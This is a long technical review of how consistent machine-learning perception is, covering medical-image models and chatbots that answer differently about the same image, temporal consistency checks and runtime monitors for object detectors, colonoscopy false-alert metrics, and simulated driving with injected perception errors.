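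The two outlines agreed on at least 97% of pixels, but the ICC of the measurements ranged from 0.40 to 0.97 within a visit and from 0.31 to 0.99 between visits. The width of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was very stable. Several measures of how much the vessels twist were among the least stable. Most pixels in such a photograph contain no vessel, so 97% agreement is easy to achieve. A small gap in the outline of one vessel changes few pixels but can considerably change the vessel's calculated shape. These results cover only good photographs, because AutoMorph had rejected the poor ones. Of the 112 images in the group with two visits, 70 remained for the comparison.

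### Running the same file twice

Some studies report perfect repeatability after giving the model exactly the same file twice. *Deep learning-based automatic meibomian gland segmentation and morphology assessment in infrared meibography* (Setu, Horstmann and colleagues, 2021) reports 0% variability and 100% repeatability for a model that outlines oil glands in the eyelid, after running it twice on the same 100 images. A person who outlined the glands twice was less consistent, with kappas of 0.87 for upper eyelids and 0.83 for lower ones.

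Any program without random steps or numerical variation would score 100% on this test, so the comparison is not good evidence that the model is more reliable than the person. The test can't show what the model would do with a new photograph of the same eyelid.

A stored image can still produce different results if a person has to mark something on it. *Intrasystem Repeatability of S-Detect for Breast Ultrasound Classification With Identical Static Images* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial software that labels breast lumps as possibly benign or possibly malignant. An operator placed a cursor near the centre of each lump, and the software outlined and classified it. At least four weeks later, an operator who did not know the first results repeated the procedure on the same images. The classification changed for 7 of 398 lumps (kappa 0.95).

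All seven changed from benign to malignant. Liang and colleagues suggest that the software's threshold favours caution, but the same threshold applied both times, so it can't explain why the second run was stricter. They also attribute the changes to the system and not to the operator, but small differences in where the operator placed the cursor seem at least as likely a cause, since they could have changed the outline. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that live scanning would add variation from the probe's position and angle.

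### Vision-language models asked again about one image

Chatbots that accept images can give different answers about the same file, because of random sampling or the rounding effects already described. *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones* (2026) reports repeated tests of whether ChatGPT and Gemini could detect pulp stones, small hard deposits inside teeth, on dental X-rays. ChatGPT gave the same answer every time for 62.5% of the images and Gemini for 37.5%. When asked which tooth was affected, Gemini changed its answer at least once for every image.

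ChatGPT gave its most common answer for each image 91% of the time on average, but its kappa was only 0.26. Agreement can be high by chance if a model nearly always gives the same answer. A model that answered "yes" at random 90% of the time, regardless of the image, would give matching answers in 82% of pairs, but its kappa would be zero.

Kappa can also make a stable model look worse than it is. *Assessing diagnostic performance of multimodal AI and human experts* (2026) gave three systems the same jaw X-rays in two rounds. The kappas were 0.94 for ChatGPT, 0.87 for Grok and 0.79 for MANUS. The published totals imply that MANUS changed between right and wrong on only 3 of 120 assessments. Its kappa is still not much higher than the 0.72 in Zambia, where 198 of 920 results changed. This is because almost all of MANUS's answers were correct, which made chance agreement high. The jaw X-ray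 study also counted a change from one wrong answer to another as agreement.

More reasoning did not always make answers more consistent. *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5's weighted kappa on radiographic anatomy fell from 0.70 in normal mode to 0.54 in thinking mode. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 both exceeded 0.94. But in normal mode Gemini was right 83% of the time and Grok only 47%, so many of Grok's consistent answers were wrong.

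Majority voting helps only when a model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (2026) tested it on 94 cases. Voting over ten answers raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's correct diagnoses from 46 to 52. The changes for Gemini 3 Pro (from 70 to 69), GPT-5 and GPT-4o were not statistically significant.

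### How often human readers disagree with themselves

Human readers can also grade the same image differently on different occasions. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, two physicians graded retinal photographs for damage from diabetes and later graded them again without seeing their first results. The weighted kappa between first and second grades was 0.69 for one physician and 0.66 for the other. They agreed better with each other, at 0.82 in the first round and 0.74 in the second, perhaps because both had changed how they graded between rounds.

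The Zambian model's 0.72 is in the same range, but the tasks and classes differ. The physicians also saw the same photographs again, while the model received new ones. In a fair comparison, both the physicians and the model would assess two separate photographs of each patient.

Perfect consistency in a grader can also be misleading. *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* (2026) showed two ophthalmologists 30 retinal images of premature babies, ten of them twice. Both gave all ten repeats the same grade as before. But one graded 26 of the 30 images as healthy and the other 29, so the repeat grades had little room to differ. A full eye examination had found severe disease in 18 of the 30, and the ophthalmologists called 14 and 17 of those healthy.

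Readers may disagree often even when kappa is high. For breast density on mammograms, *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* (2026) cites weighted kappas of 0.80 to 0.84 between two radiologists, with disagreement on up to 32.4% of examinations. Density helps determine which women are offered additional scans, so a one-category change can matter even though it counts as minor in weighted kappa.

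### What a second image costs

A clinic that takes two images of each patient needs a rule for conflicting results. It can treat a patient as positive if either image is positive, or only if both are.

The flip rate determines how much these rules can change the error rates. Suppose a model misses a share m of sick patients on a single image, and a share d of sick patients change class between images. If both images are equally good on average, taking the worst result reduces the misses to m − d/2, and requiring two positives raises them to m + d/2. For healthy patients with a false-alarm rate f and a flip rate e, taking the worst result raises the false-alarm rate to f + e/2, and requiring two positives reduces it to f − e/2.

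Suppose 50 of 1,000 women have precancer. Using one image of each woman, the model misses 10 of the 50 and falsely flags 100 healthy women. Its result changes between the two images for 6 of the women with precancer and 60 of the healthy women.

| Rule | Precancers missed | False referrals |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 10 | 100 |
| Positive if either image is positive | 7 | 130 |
| Positive only if both are positive | 13 | 70 |

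Taking the worst result finds three more precancers and causes 30 more false referrals, or ten for each extra precancer found. That may be acceptable if a referral leads to an examination, but perhaps not if it leads to an operation.

In the breast ultrasound study, every change was from benign to malignant, so the second run gave the same results as taking the worse of the two. Missed cancers fell from 9 to 7 of 228, and false alarms rose from 23 to 28 of 170 benign lumps. In a screening programme, where few women have cancer, the same rates would produce many more false alarms for each additional cancer found.

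In Zambia, the model flagged 197 women as having precancer on the first picture and 218 on the second. Counting women as positive if either picture was flagged would give 245, while requiring both would give 170. Treatment for the 75 women flagged on only one picture would depend on the rule.

Averaging the scores is a compromise that uses how strongly each image points to disease. If the errors of k images are independent, the ICC of their average is

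k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC].

Averaging two images would therefore raise an ICC of 0.90 to about 0.95. If the threshold selects the top tenth of scores, repeating the whole procedure would reverse about 22% of positive results instead of 31%. The improvement would be smaller if the same shadow or unusual anatomy caused errors in the model's output for both images.

Altered copies of one image are a poor substitute for new photographs. Young and colleagues averaged a model's predictions over altered copies of each skin photograph, but this did not improve how well it ranked melanomas above harmless moles. The copies add no information about the lesion, whereas a second photograph may show an edge that was blurred in the first.

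A clinic could also take a third picture only when the first two lead to different decisions. If the clinic in Zambia treated only women in the precancer class, 75 of the 920 would need a third picture. The clinic could then follow the majority result, or a nurse could examine those women herself, which would also catch some errors that the model repeats in every picture.

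## Tests of filters and plausibility checks: what they hide and what they expose

When a model gives different results for two photographs of the same patient, a clinic can average them or treat the disagreement as a reason to look again. The same choice arises many times a second in video processing. If a detector finds a pedestrian, misses her in the next frame and then finds her again, a filter can fill the gap so that the car keeps braking. A plausibility check instead flags the gap as a probable detector failure. A system can do both, so that the planner gets the steady track it needs and the engineers learn about the miss.

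### A rule for gaps between frames

One simple check requires that an object seen in frames t−1 and t+1 also be present in frame t. Let D(t) be 1 if the detector finds the object in frame t and 0 if it does not. The check flags frame t when

D(t−1) = 1, D(t) = 0 and D(t+1) = 1.

The program first has to determine whether the boxes in frames t−1 and t+1 belong to the same object, for example by measuring their overlap. It also can't check frame t until frame t+1 arrives. At ten frames per second, this takes 0.1 seconds, which is harmless for logging but adds delay if the car waits for the result.

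The rule catches only gaps of a single frame. If a detector misses 10% of frames independently, 81% of the misses (0.9²) have a detection in both neighbouring frames. In the earlier Markov chain, where 80% of misses are followed by another miss, only 4% (0.2²) do. A rule that flags every gap shorter than one second would catch 87% of the gaps in the chain and 62% of the missed frames. But it would also flag more correct gaps, such as when a pedestrian walks behind a tree.

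### Finding missed cars without human labels

Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, looked for missed cars by comparing a detector's output with two other estimates of where cars should be. The first came from a tracker that followed cars from earlier frames. The second used two side-by-side cameras, and the program shifted each box from the right-hand image to its expected place in the left-hand image. A tracked car or shifted box with no matching detection was a possible miss.

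Some of these candidates are wrong, because a tracker can drift off its car and one camera may see a car clearly when the other cannot. The researchers therefore used a separate classifier to judge each candidate by features such as its position, size, confidence and overlap with other boxes. They trained the detectors, tracker and classifier on images from a computer game and tested them on KITTI, a set of real driving recordings. The table gives the average precision, which would be 1 if every real miss ranked above every false candidate.

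| Detector | Tracker, all candidates | Tracker, with classifier | Second camera, all candidates | Second camera, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The two comparisons mostly found different errors. With RRC, the most accurate detector, the tracker comparison flagged 1,335 misses and the camera comparison flagged 1,509, but only 493 appeared in both lists. Adding the flagged cars to RRC's output raised its F1 score, which reflects both missed and false detections, from 84.0% to 87.5%.

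The score of 0.94 covers only the candidates, so it doesn't mean that the method found 94% of missed cars. A car that the detector never finds does not become a candidate, as Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge. False detections can also cause errors. If the detector reports a car that isn't there in one image and not in the next, the disappearance looks like a miss.

### Model assertions

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) proposed a general form for such checks, called a model assertion. It is a short program that examines a model's inputs and outputs and scores how serious any apparent error is. The paper's flicker rule lets an object change between present and absent at most once within T seconds. An object may enter or leave the scene, but one that appears, vanishes and reappears within that time breaks the rule.

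The developer chooses T to suit the task. For a model that reads heart recordings, the researchers set T to 30 seconds, because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal before a doctor diagnoses atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The model should therefore not switch from one diagnosis to another and back within that time.

In a precision check of 50 random cases flagged by each rule, the model's output was wrong in 96% of the flicker cases, 88% of the cases where an object appeared too briefly, and all of the heart-rhythm cases. In 98% of the cases flagged because camera and laser detections disagreed, at least one of the two was wrong. These figures don't show how many errors the rules missed.

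The rules also caught errors that a check for low confidence would have missed. In street video, some wrong boxes had higher confidence scores than about 94% of all boxes. A missing box has no score, so for flicker the researchers used the average score of the boxes around the gap.

The researchers then used the flagged errors to retrain the street-video detector. A program filled each gap with a box based on nearby frames, and they used these boxes as training labels. After training on 750 frames with flicker and 250 random frames, the detector's average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9, without any new human labels. The original detector had learned from still photographs, and the test video showed the same street on another day, so part of the gain may have come from adapting to that street and camera. For the heart model, a similar method raised accuracy only from 70.7% to 72.1%.

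Inconsistencies can also help engineers decide which frames people should label. In *Temporal Coherence for Active Learning in Videos*, Zolfaghari Bengar, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2019) tracked each detection up to three frames forwards and backwards. They treated a detection without support in nearby frames as a probable false alarm, and a tracked object without a detection as a probable miss.

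On simulated road videos, labelling the 12% of frames this method chose gave 95.3% of the accuracy achieved by labelling all of them. Choosing frames at random gave 92.0%, and choosing those where the detector was least certain gave 95.0%. On real videos, with 10% of frames labelled, the method reached 98.9% and both alternatives reached 97.8%. Checking for inconsistencies helped, but only slightly more than using the detector's own uncertainty.

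### Rules in temporal logic

Developers can also write checks in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "always", "until" and "in the previous frame". A general program can then check any rule written in it. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to check a detector and a tracker in a driving simulator.

The first rule requires any object that has a confidence score above 0.8 and is not near the edge of the image to have been present in the previous frame with a score above 0.7. The edge condition prevents false alarms when objects enter or leave the camera's view. The second rule requires each box to share at least 30% of its area with the same object's box in the previous frame.

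Checking the first rule took about 7 microseconds per frame with two objects and 540 microseconds with ten, so it could easily keep up with live video. However, Balakrishnan and colleagues reported only computing times, so their results don't show how many violations were real errors.

Both rules depend on the tracker to recognise the same object in successive frames. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a more expressive logic but also assumes that the tracker's identities are correct. If a tracker gives a pedestrian a new identity after every gap, the record shows one person leaving and another arriving, so a flicker rule that relies on those identities would flag nothing.

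*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does not identify objects. It converts each camera image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes, and measures its distance from the embeddings of reference images. In one example, a robot must not grasp an object. The distance from images of the ungrasped object rose from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the monitor raised an alarm when it passed the threshold of 0.409. At 0.403 the margin was only 0.006, so a small change in the image could make such a monitor flicker too.

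### Learned monitors from 2026

A monitor can learn what to check instead of following written rules. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes one that learns the usual size of boxes in each part of the image and how labels change between frames. But a missed object may leave no box to check, so *TRIM* examines the detector's internal values. It summarises each frame's values with statistics such as their average and spread, and a small network checks these summaries across several frames for signs of a miss.

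In the test, the detector missed at least one road user in the area ahead in 15% of frames. The table shows the false-alarm rate of *TRIM*'s best version at different settings. The last column shows how often an alarm would be correct, calculated from these rates.

| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Other frames that it flags | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
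| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

Since 15% of random alarms would be correct, the monitor gives only a weak warning. *TRIM* proposes it as an extra signal that takes little compute, rather than a complete safety mechanism. Monitors based on the detector's confidence did worse than chance, probably because frames with a miss tended to contain more objects and so had a higher maximum score.

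Training a monitor also requires a definition of failure. *TRIM* counts a frame as a failure if the detector misses any relevant object. *LFA* (2026), a monitor for camera detectors, does the same, because average accuracy over a frame can hide a single missed pedestrian.

A false-alarm rate measured during development may not hold in use. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. One monitor, set to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs, raised them in 26.5% during the test. Another, which used disagreement between a model's randomly sampled outputs as a warning, had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

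*RESCUE* also found that run length could make a monitor look much better than it was. Every failed run reached the 220-step limit, so a monitor could identify many failures just by recognising long runs. One simple monitor counted the steps since the robot had last made progress. Its ranking score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.979 to 0.637 after correcting for run length.

### Colonoscopy: which alerts count

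Doctors already use detection software in colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The software draws a box on the live video around anything that may be a polyp, a growth that can develop into cancer. Many boxes appear around folds, bubbles or stool and vanish almost immediately. The reported number of false alarms depends heavily on whether it includes these brief alerts.

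Holzwanger, Bilal and colleagues (2021) compared cut-offs for alert duration on 62 recorded examinations in *Benchmarking definitions of false-positive alerts during computer-aided polyp detection in colonoscopy*. For each cut-off, the table adds up their counts of all alerts that lasted at least that long.

| Shortest alert counted | False alerts | Per examination |
|---|---|---|
| Any duration | 1,635 | 26.4 |
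| 0.5 seconds | 137 | 2.2 |
| 1 second | 26 | 0.4 |
| 2 seconds | 3 | 0.05 |

The reported specificity, the share of negative cases correctly left unmarked, was 93.2% at half a second, 98.6% at one second and 99.8% at two seconds. These values match a calculation that treats every uncounted false alert as a correct negative. For example, 111 alerts lasted between half a second and one second, and (1,635 − 111)/1,635 is 93.2%. Increasing the number of brief false alerts therefore improves the score. Doubling the number shorter than half a second would raise 93.2% to 96.5%, although the doctor would see almost twice as many false boxes.

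The cut-off applied only to false alerts, while a polyp counted as found even if its box appeared only for an instant. Holzwanger and colleagues recommend a cut-off of two seconds, which gives the doctor time to rinse away bubbles and flatten folds, but they acknowledge that they did not test its effect on real polyps. *Computer-Aided Detection False Positives in Colonoscopy* (Hsieh, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites a video study in which missed polyps had been visible for less time than detected ones. Ignoring brief alerts could therefore make the software miss more polyps.

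Hsieh and colleagues also show that definitions of a false alert vary widely. Trials that did not define false alerts, or counted only continuously tracked ones, reported 0.07 to 0.2 per examination, while studies that counted alerts of any duration reported 26 to 27. Researchers can also measure the time doctors spend on false alerts. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* describes a study with 27.3 false alerts per examination, of which only 5.7% needed further inspection, for 4.8 seconds each. This added about 1% to the time spent withdrawing the camera. Even so, more than 80% of gastroenterologists in a survey were concerned about excessive false alerts.

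Brief alerts that are left out of a statistic still appear on the screen. A filter can remove them, but it may also delay correct alerts. In *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software*, the software's median delay in marking a polyp was 0.48 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for doctors. If the software showed an alert only after a detection had lasted two seconds, its median delay would rise to about 2.5 seconds, and it would usually mark a polyp after the doctor had noticed it.

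*A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested a shorter delay in practice. System B used a Kalman filter and was trained only on sharp images, while system A had no such filter. The table shows the number of false alerts in 50 minutes of video without polyps.

| Duration of false alert | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 seconds | 22 | 41 |
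| 0.1 to 1 second | 117 | 11 |
| 1 to 2 seconds | 23 | 9 |
| More than 2 seconds | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 164 | 62 |

System A produced 2.6 times as many false alerts as System B in total, but 6.8 times as many counting only alerts longer than 0.1 seconds. Chung and colleagues consider shorter alerts unlikely to attract a doctor's attention. System B took longer to mark a polyp, 1.01 seconds compared with 0.53 for System A.

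Despite this delay, doctors using system B found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 50.4% of patients, compared with 43.4% with system A and 44.3% without software. Chung and colleagues suggest that frequent false alerts distracted doctors or led them to ignore the boxes. Half a second of extra delay may be worthwhile when a person has to judge every alert. However, the researchers can't attribute the improvement to the filter alone, because they did not assign patients at random and the two systems had different training images.

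### Consistent errors and surprising objects

An error that stays the same in every frame passes a consistency check. In the earlier example, the detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes in 91% of frames, but the three-frame rule would flag only about 0.7% of frames, because it needs a detection on both sides of a miss. If the detector missed her every time, the rule would flag nothing. A rule that each object must have been present in the previous frame would likewise accept a phantom car that stays on the road ahead for 19 seconds. Comparing the camera with a laser scanner could reveal such errors, unless both make the same mistake.

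Checks can also reject real objects that behave unexpectedly. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in the middle of the image and immediately gets a score of 0.85. She breaks Balakrishnan and colleagues' first rule, because she was not visible in the previous frame. A child running across the road at 4 m/s could break the second rule. At ten frames per second, the child moves 0.4 metres between frames, so if the child's box is half a metre wide, successive boxes share only 20% of their area.

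The harm from such a mistake depends on what the system does with the flag. If it only logs the flag, an engineer loses a little time, but if it deletes the detection, the car may fail to brake for the child. Kang and colleagues suggest that an assertion could also shut down an autopilot, but a false alarm would then force the driver to take over unexpectedly.

### How a tracker can hide a worsening detector

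A tracker that fills gaps well can hide the detector's decline from the system's operators. Suppose a tracker drops a car only after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and dirt builds up on the camera's lens. The table shows how long the tracker would keep a visible car on average, assuming ten frames per second and independent misses.

| Frames in which the detector misses the car | Average time until the tracker loses it |
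|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 years |
| 30% | 2 hours |
| 50% | 1.7 minutes |
| 70% | 8 seconds |

An operator who saw only the tracker's output would notice almost nothing as the miss rate rose from 10% to 30%. At 50%, the tracker would lose cars every couple of minutes. Real misses often come in runs, so losses would begin at a lower miss rate, but the tracker would still hide the shorter gaps.

One remedy is to log the raw and filtered outputs side by side and calculate the share of tracked positions that have no matching detection. In this example, that share would rise from 10% to 30% while the tracker's output still looked normal. Logging the raw confidence scores could give an earlier warning. If a car's average score fell from 0.8 to 0.6 and the threshold were 0.5, the detector might still find the car in every frame, but by a much narrower margin.

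The log should also record the place, weather and traffic, because the share of unmatched positions can rise for reasons unrelated to the detector. In dense traffic, for example, cars hide one another more often, and the tracker correctly continues their tracks without new detections.

Ramanagopal and colleagues' experiment supports this remedy, since their tracker method compares these two outputs. They mapped the suspected misses in recordings from Oxford and found that several junctions had about twice the error rate of others that looked similar. Engineers could use such a map to choose where to test further. The recordings had no human labels, so the researchers could not confirm how many of the suspected misses were real.

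The retraining results suggest that raw errors are worth keeping, because Kang and colleagues improved their detector by retraining it on frames whose flicker a filter would have smoothed away. They also propose showing assertion results on dashboards. But neither experiment tested whether operators notice a failing detector sooner when they see both outputs, so the evidence for that benefit is indirect.

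Comparing the logs can't reveal an object that the detector never finds, because it is missing from both logs. To estimate how often this happens, engineers need another sensor or people who label a random sample of frames, including frames that no check flagged.

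## Simulated driving: what unstable perception does to vehicle control

Comparing a detector's raw output with a tracker's can show missed detections, but not whether the car would have stopped in time. To test that safely, engineers let driving software control a simulated car and add errors to the software's perception data.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the software processes recorded frames, and the tester compares its planned path with the one a human driver took. The plan never moves the car. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, and the detector misses a pedestrian for one second while the human driver in the recording brakes at 4 m/s². The next frames come from a car that has slowed to 16 m/s, whatever the software planned.

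In a closed-loop test, the simulated car carries out the plan, so each error affects the input the software receives next. After the same missed second, the car is still travelling at 20 m/s and is two metres closer to the pedestrian than if it had braked. With hard braking at 8 m/s², it now needs 25 metres to stop instead of 16.

Open-loop scores can also hide instability in the plan. Kim and Kong (2026), in *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals*, point out that successive plans can differ sharply in direction or speed even when their average position error is small. A path that alternates between 30 centimetres too far left and 30 too far right has a small average error but makes the steering swing. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that a model with strong open-loop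 scores may fail when it controls the vehicle. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tries to correct closed-loop failures, including stalling and abrupt braking or acceleration.

A tester can run a real detector on the simulator's images or replace it with a perception error model. The error model takes the true list of objects from the simulator and removes, adds or moves some of them before the planner receives the list. It needs less computation than a detector and lets the tester choose the errors.

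### A car ahead and a pedestrian crossing

In 2020, Piazzoni and colleagues used perception error models to test Apollo 3.5 in LGSVL, an open-source driving simulator. They bypassed Apollo's perception and gave its planner an altered object list. In the car-following tests, Apollo approached a slower vehicle on a straight road and followed it to a red light. The other vehicle averaged 7, 10 or 15 m/s.

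A two-state Markov chain determined when the vehicle was missing from the list. The researchers varied the share of time the vehicle was detected from 0% to 100%, and set the average time before a change of state to as much as 10 seconds. They ran each setting at least 30 times.

More frequent detection prevented more collisions until the vehicle was detected about 75% of the time, after which the success rate stopped improving. The 75% figure is approximate because a success rate measured over 30 runs can have a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough.

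If Apollo's car is travelling at 15 m/s and the vehicle ahead at 7 m/s, the distance between them shrinks by 8 metres every second. It shrinks by 1.6 metres during a 0.2-second gap in detection, after which the planner can start braking again, and by 40 metres during a five-second gap.

In the pedestrian tests, Piazzoni and colleagues first added random position errors, with standard deviations of up to 12% in distance and 1.5 degrees in direction. The errors made little difference. When the pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, Apollo failed even with perfect perception, so that failure came from its planning.

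In a further simulation, Apollo detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame but lost track of her with a set probability, so it could treat the next detection as a new person. This imitated a failure in the Tempe crash. Safety fell as track losses became more frequent. When the probability of a loss approached 0.5, Apollo could not estimate her speed, did not predict that she would cross its path and did not brake.

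Frequent short interruptions were therefore easier to handle than rare long ones in car-following, but they were dangerous in the jaywalking test. Piazzoni and colleagues explain that the vehicle ahead is always in the car's path, so its current position is enough reason to slow down. The pedestrian starts outside the path, so only her movement shows that a collision is coming.

The system needs at least two linked positions to estimate her speed, and more for a steady estimate. If it needs five, it must keep the track for four steps in a row. The chance of that is 66% if it loses the track in 10% of steps, but only 6% if it loses the track in half of them. Without a speed estimate, the planner might react only when she enters the two-metre-wide strip that the car will occupy. At 1.5 m/s, she reaches the middle of that strip 0.7 seconds later. A car at 20 m/s covers 13 metres in that time,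 about half the distance it needs to stop.

The two tests also introduced different faults, missed detections in one and lost tracks in the other. A track can continue through a missed frame, but losing the track erases the pedestrian's history even though the detector finds her in every frame.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) compared intermittent errors with permanent ones in 18,356 simulated runs at an intersection. The car had to cross between five vehicles that had right of way. The errors included missing vehicles, phantom vehicles, wrong positions and delays. At the 10% setting, an intermittent error was active in a random 10% of the software's 14.5-millisecond cycles, and a permanent error was active throughout a random 10% of runs.

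The total time with errors was therefore about the same, but the errors were grouped differently. Intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.34 compared with runs without added errors, and permanent errors multiplied them by 3.86. Settings of 1% and 5% did not clearly change the odds, while 50% multiplied them by 8.5. The effects also depended on the traffic. Hiding or inventing the first vehicle multiplied the odds by about six, but hiding or inventing the third reduced them to a quarter.

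The result for the distance to other vehicles is doubtful. With permanent errors, the average minimum distance fell by 1.73 metres from 8.62 metres. Across all the settings, only about 18% of these runs should have contained an error. If the other 82% matched the runs without added errors, the distance in the affected runs would have had to fall by an average of 9.5 metres, which is impossible from a starting average of 8.62 metres. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results look less affected, since the 1% and 5% settings stayed close to the baseline.

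### How flicker becomes oscillation

When the planner has a slower car in its object list, it sets a target speed to match. If the detector misses the car for long enough, the tracker drops it from the list and the planner returns the target to cruising speed. A controller turns the difference between target and actual speed into braking or throttle, and the vehicle responds after a lag.

Suppose a car set to cruise at 20 m/s is doing 16 m/s when it first detects a car ahead doing 12 m/s. The detection then alternates between present and absent every second. The controller requests an acceleration, in m/s², equal to half the difference between the target and actual speeds. In each half-second, the actual acceleration moves halfway to the requested value.

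| Time (s) | Car ahead in the plan | Target speed (m/s) | Requested acceleration (m/s²) | Actual acceleration (m/s²) | Speed at the end (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.5 | Yes | 12 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 15.5 |
| 0.5–1 | Yes | 12 | −1.8 | −1.4 | 14.8 |
| 1–1.5 | No | 20 | +2.6 | +0.6 | 15.1 |
| 1.5–2 | No | 20 | +2.4 | +1.5 | 15.9 |
| 2–2.5 | Yes | 12 | −1.9 | −0.2 | 15.8 |
| 2.5–3 | Yes | 12 | −1.9 | −1.0 | 15.3 |
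| 3–3.5 | No | 20 | +2.4 | +0.7 | 15.6 |
| 3.5–4 | No | 20 | +2.2 | +1.4 | 16.3 |

The simulated car alternates between braking and accelerating. When it detects the car ahead again after two seconds, the effect of the throttle has not yet faded, so the simulated car barely slows during the next half-second. After four seconds, it is 14 metres closer to the car ahead and still travelling at 16.3 m/s. With steady detection, it would have slowed to 12.2 m/s and come only 7 metres closer.

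A comfortable ride is poor evidence that the perception is stable enough. If the detection flickered faster, alternating every tenth of a second, the lag would remove most of the jerking, but the speed would still hover around 16 m/s, halfway between the two targets. The car would keep closing on the one ahead at 4 m/s until the planner set a lower target.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, derive a condition that keeps control errors bounded when detections come and go at random. Consider one error, such as the deviation from the desired following distance. Suppose it shrinks at rate a while the detector finds the car ahead and grows at rate b while it does not. If periods of detection last d seconds on average and gaps last g seconds, the condition reduces to

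1/g > 2b + b/(a·d).

Suppose a is 1 per second, b is 0.5 per second, and the detector finds the car 75% of the time. If detections last 1.5 seconds and gaps 0.5 seconds on average, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1.33, so the condition holds. If they last 6 and 2 seconds, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 1.08, so the condition fails and the average squared error grows without limit. With these values of a and b, no detection rate can make up for gaps that average more than one second. This agrees with the car-following tests, although the error in a real car would not keep growing exponentially, because speed is limited and the planner can change its behaviour.

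### Planned paths that change from frame to frame

End-to-end driving models turn sensor data into a planned path, without necessarily passing an object list to a separate planner, but the path can still be unstable. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes models that propose several candidate paths in each frame and follow the one with the highest score. When two candidates, such as passing a parked van and waiting behind it, have almost equal scores, the choice can flip between frames.

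To measure such changes, they compare each planned path with the previous one, after converting both to the same coordinates. Their score, trajectory prediction consistency, is

TPC = (1/N) × √[Σ (Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁)² × M],

where Pₜ and Pₜ₋₁ are the current and previous paths, M limits the comparison to the period that both cover, and N is the number of paths in the test set. The result is in metres, and a lower value means more consistent plans. As with other stability scores, a model that never changed its output would get a perfect result.

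Their method, MomAD, starts from 18 candidate paths, six each for turning left, turning right and going straight. It selects the one closest to the previous path by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. A network then combines this candidate with information from the previous frame's candidates to generate new paths. The car follows the one with the highest score, so it can still change course. During training, the researchers add noise to the model's internal descriptions of objects so that it learns to tolerate unstable detections.

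On recordings of turns, MomAD reduced the six-second TPC to 1.93 metres, from 2.90 for SparseDrive, the model it builds on. The abstract reports a 26% lower collision rate, but the results show a fall from 2.57% to 2.31%, which is 0.26 percentage points, or about 10%. The difference is roughly two of the 680 samples.

The closed-loop test used Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. Song and colleagues added MomAD to SparseDrive and to another model, a version of VAD that proposes several paths.

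| Model | Driving score | Successful routes | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD with several paths | 42.87 | 15.91% | 47.22 |
| VAD with MomAD | 45.35 | 17.44% | 49.34 |
| SparseDrive | 44.54 | 16.71% | 48.63 |
| SparseDrive with MomAD | 47.91 | 18.11% | 51.20 |

All the scores improved, but the gain in success was only about three routes in each case. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) later reported more consistent paths than MomAD on ordinary recordings, with a TPC of 1.04 metres at four seconds, compared with 1.19 for MomAD. At six seconds their TPCs were almost equal.

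Kim and Kong reduced instability by changing the training examples. They sorted expert driving into five modes, including cruising, turning and slowing down, and smoothed it with a set of Kalman filters, one for each mode. A mode's filter got more weight when the scene suggested that mode, such as turning when the road curved. They trained the model on both the original and the smoothed paths. They used no filter while the model was driving, so the method added no filtering delay.

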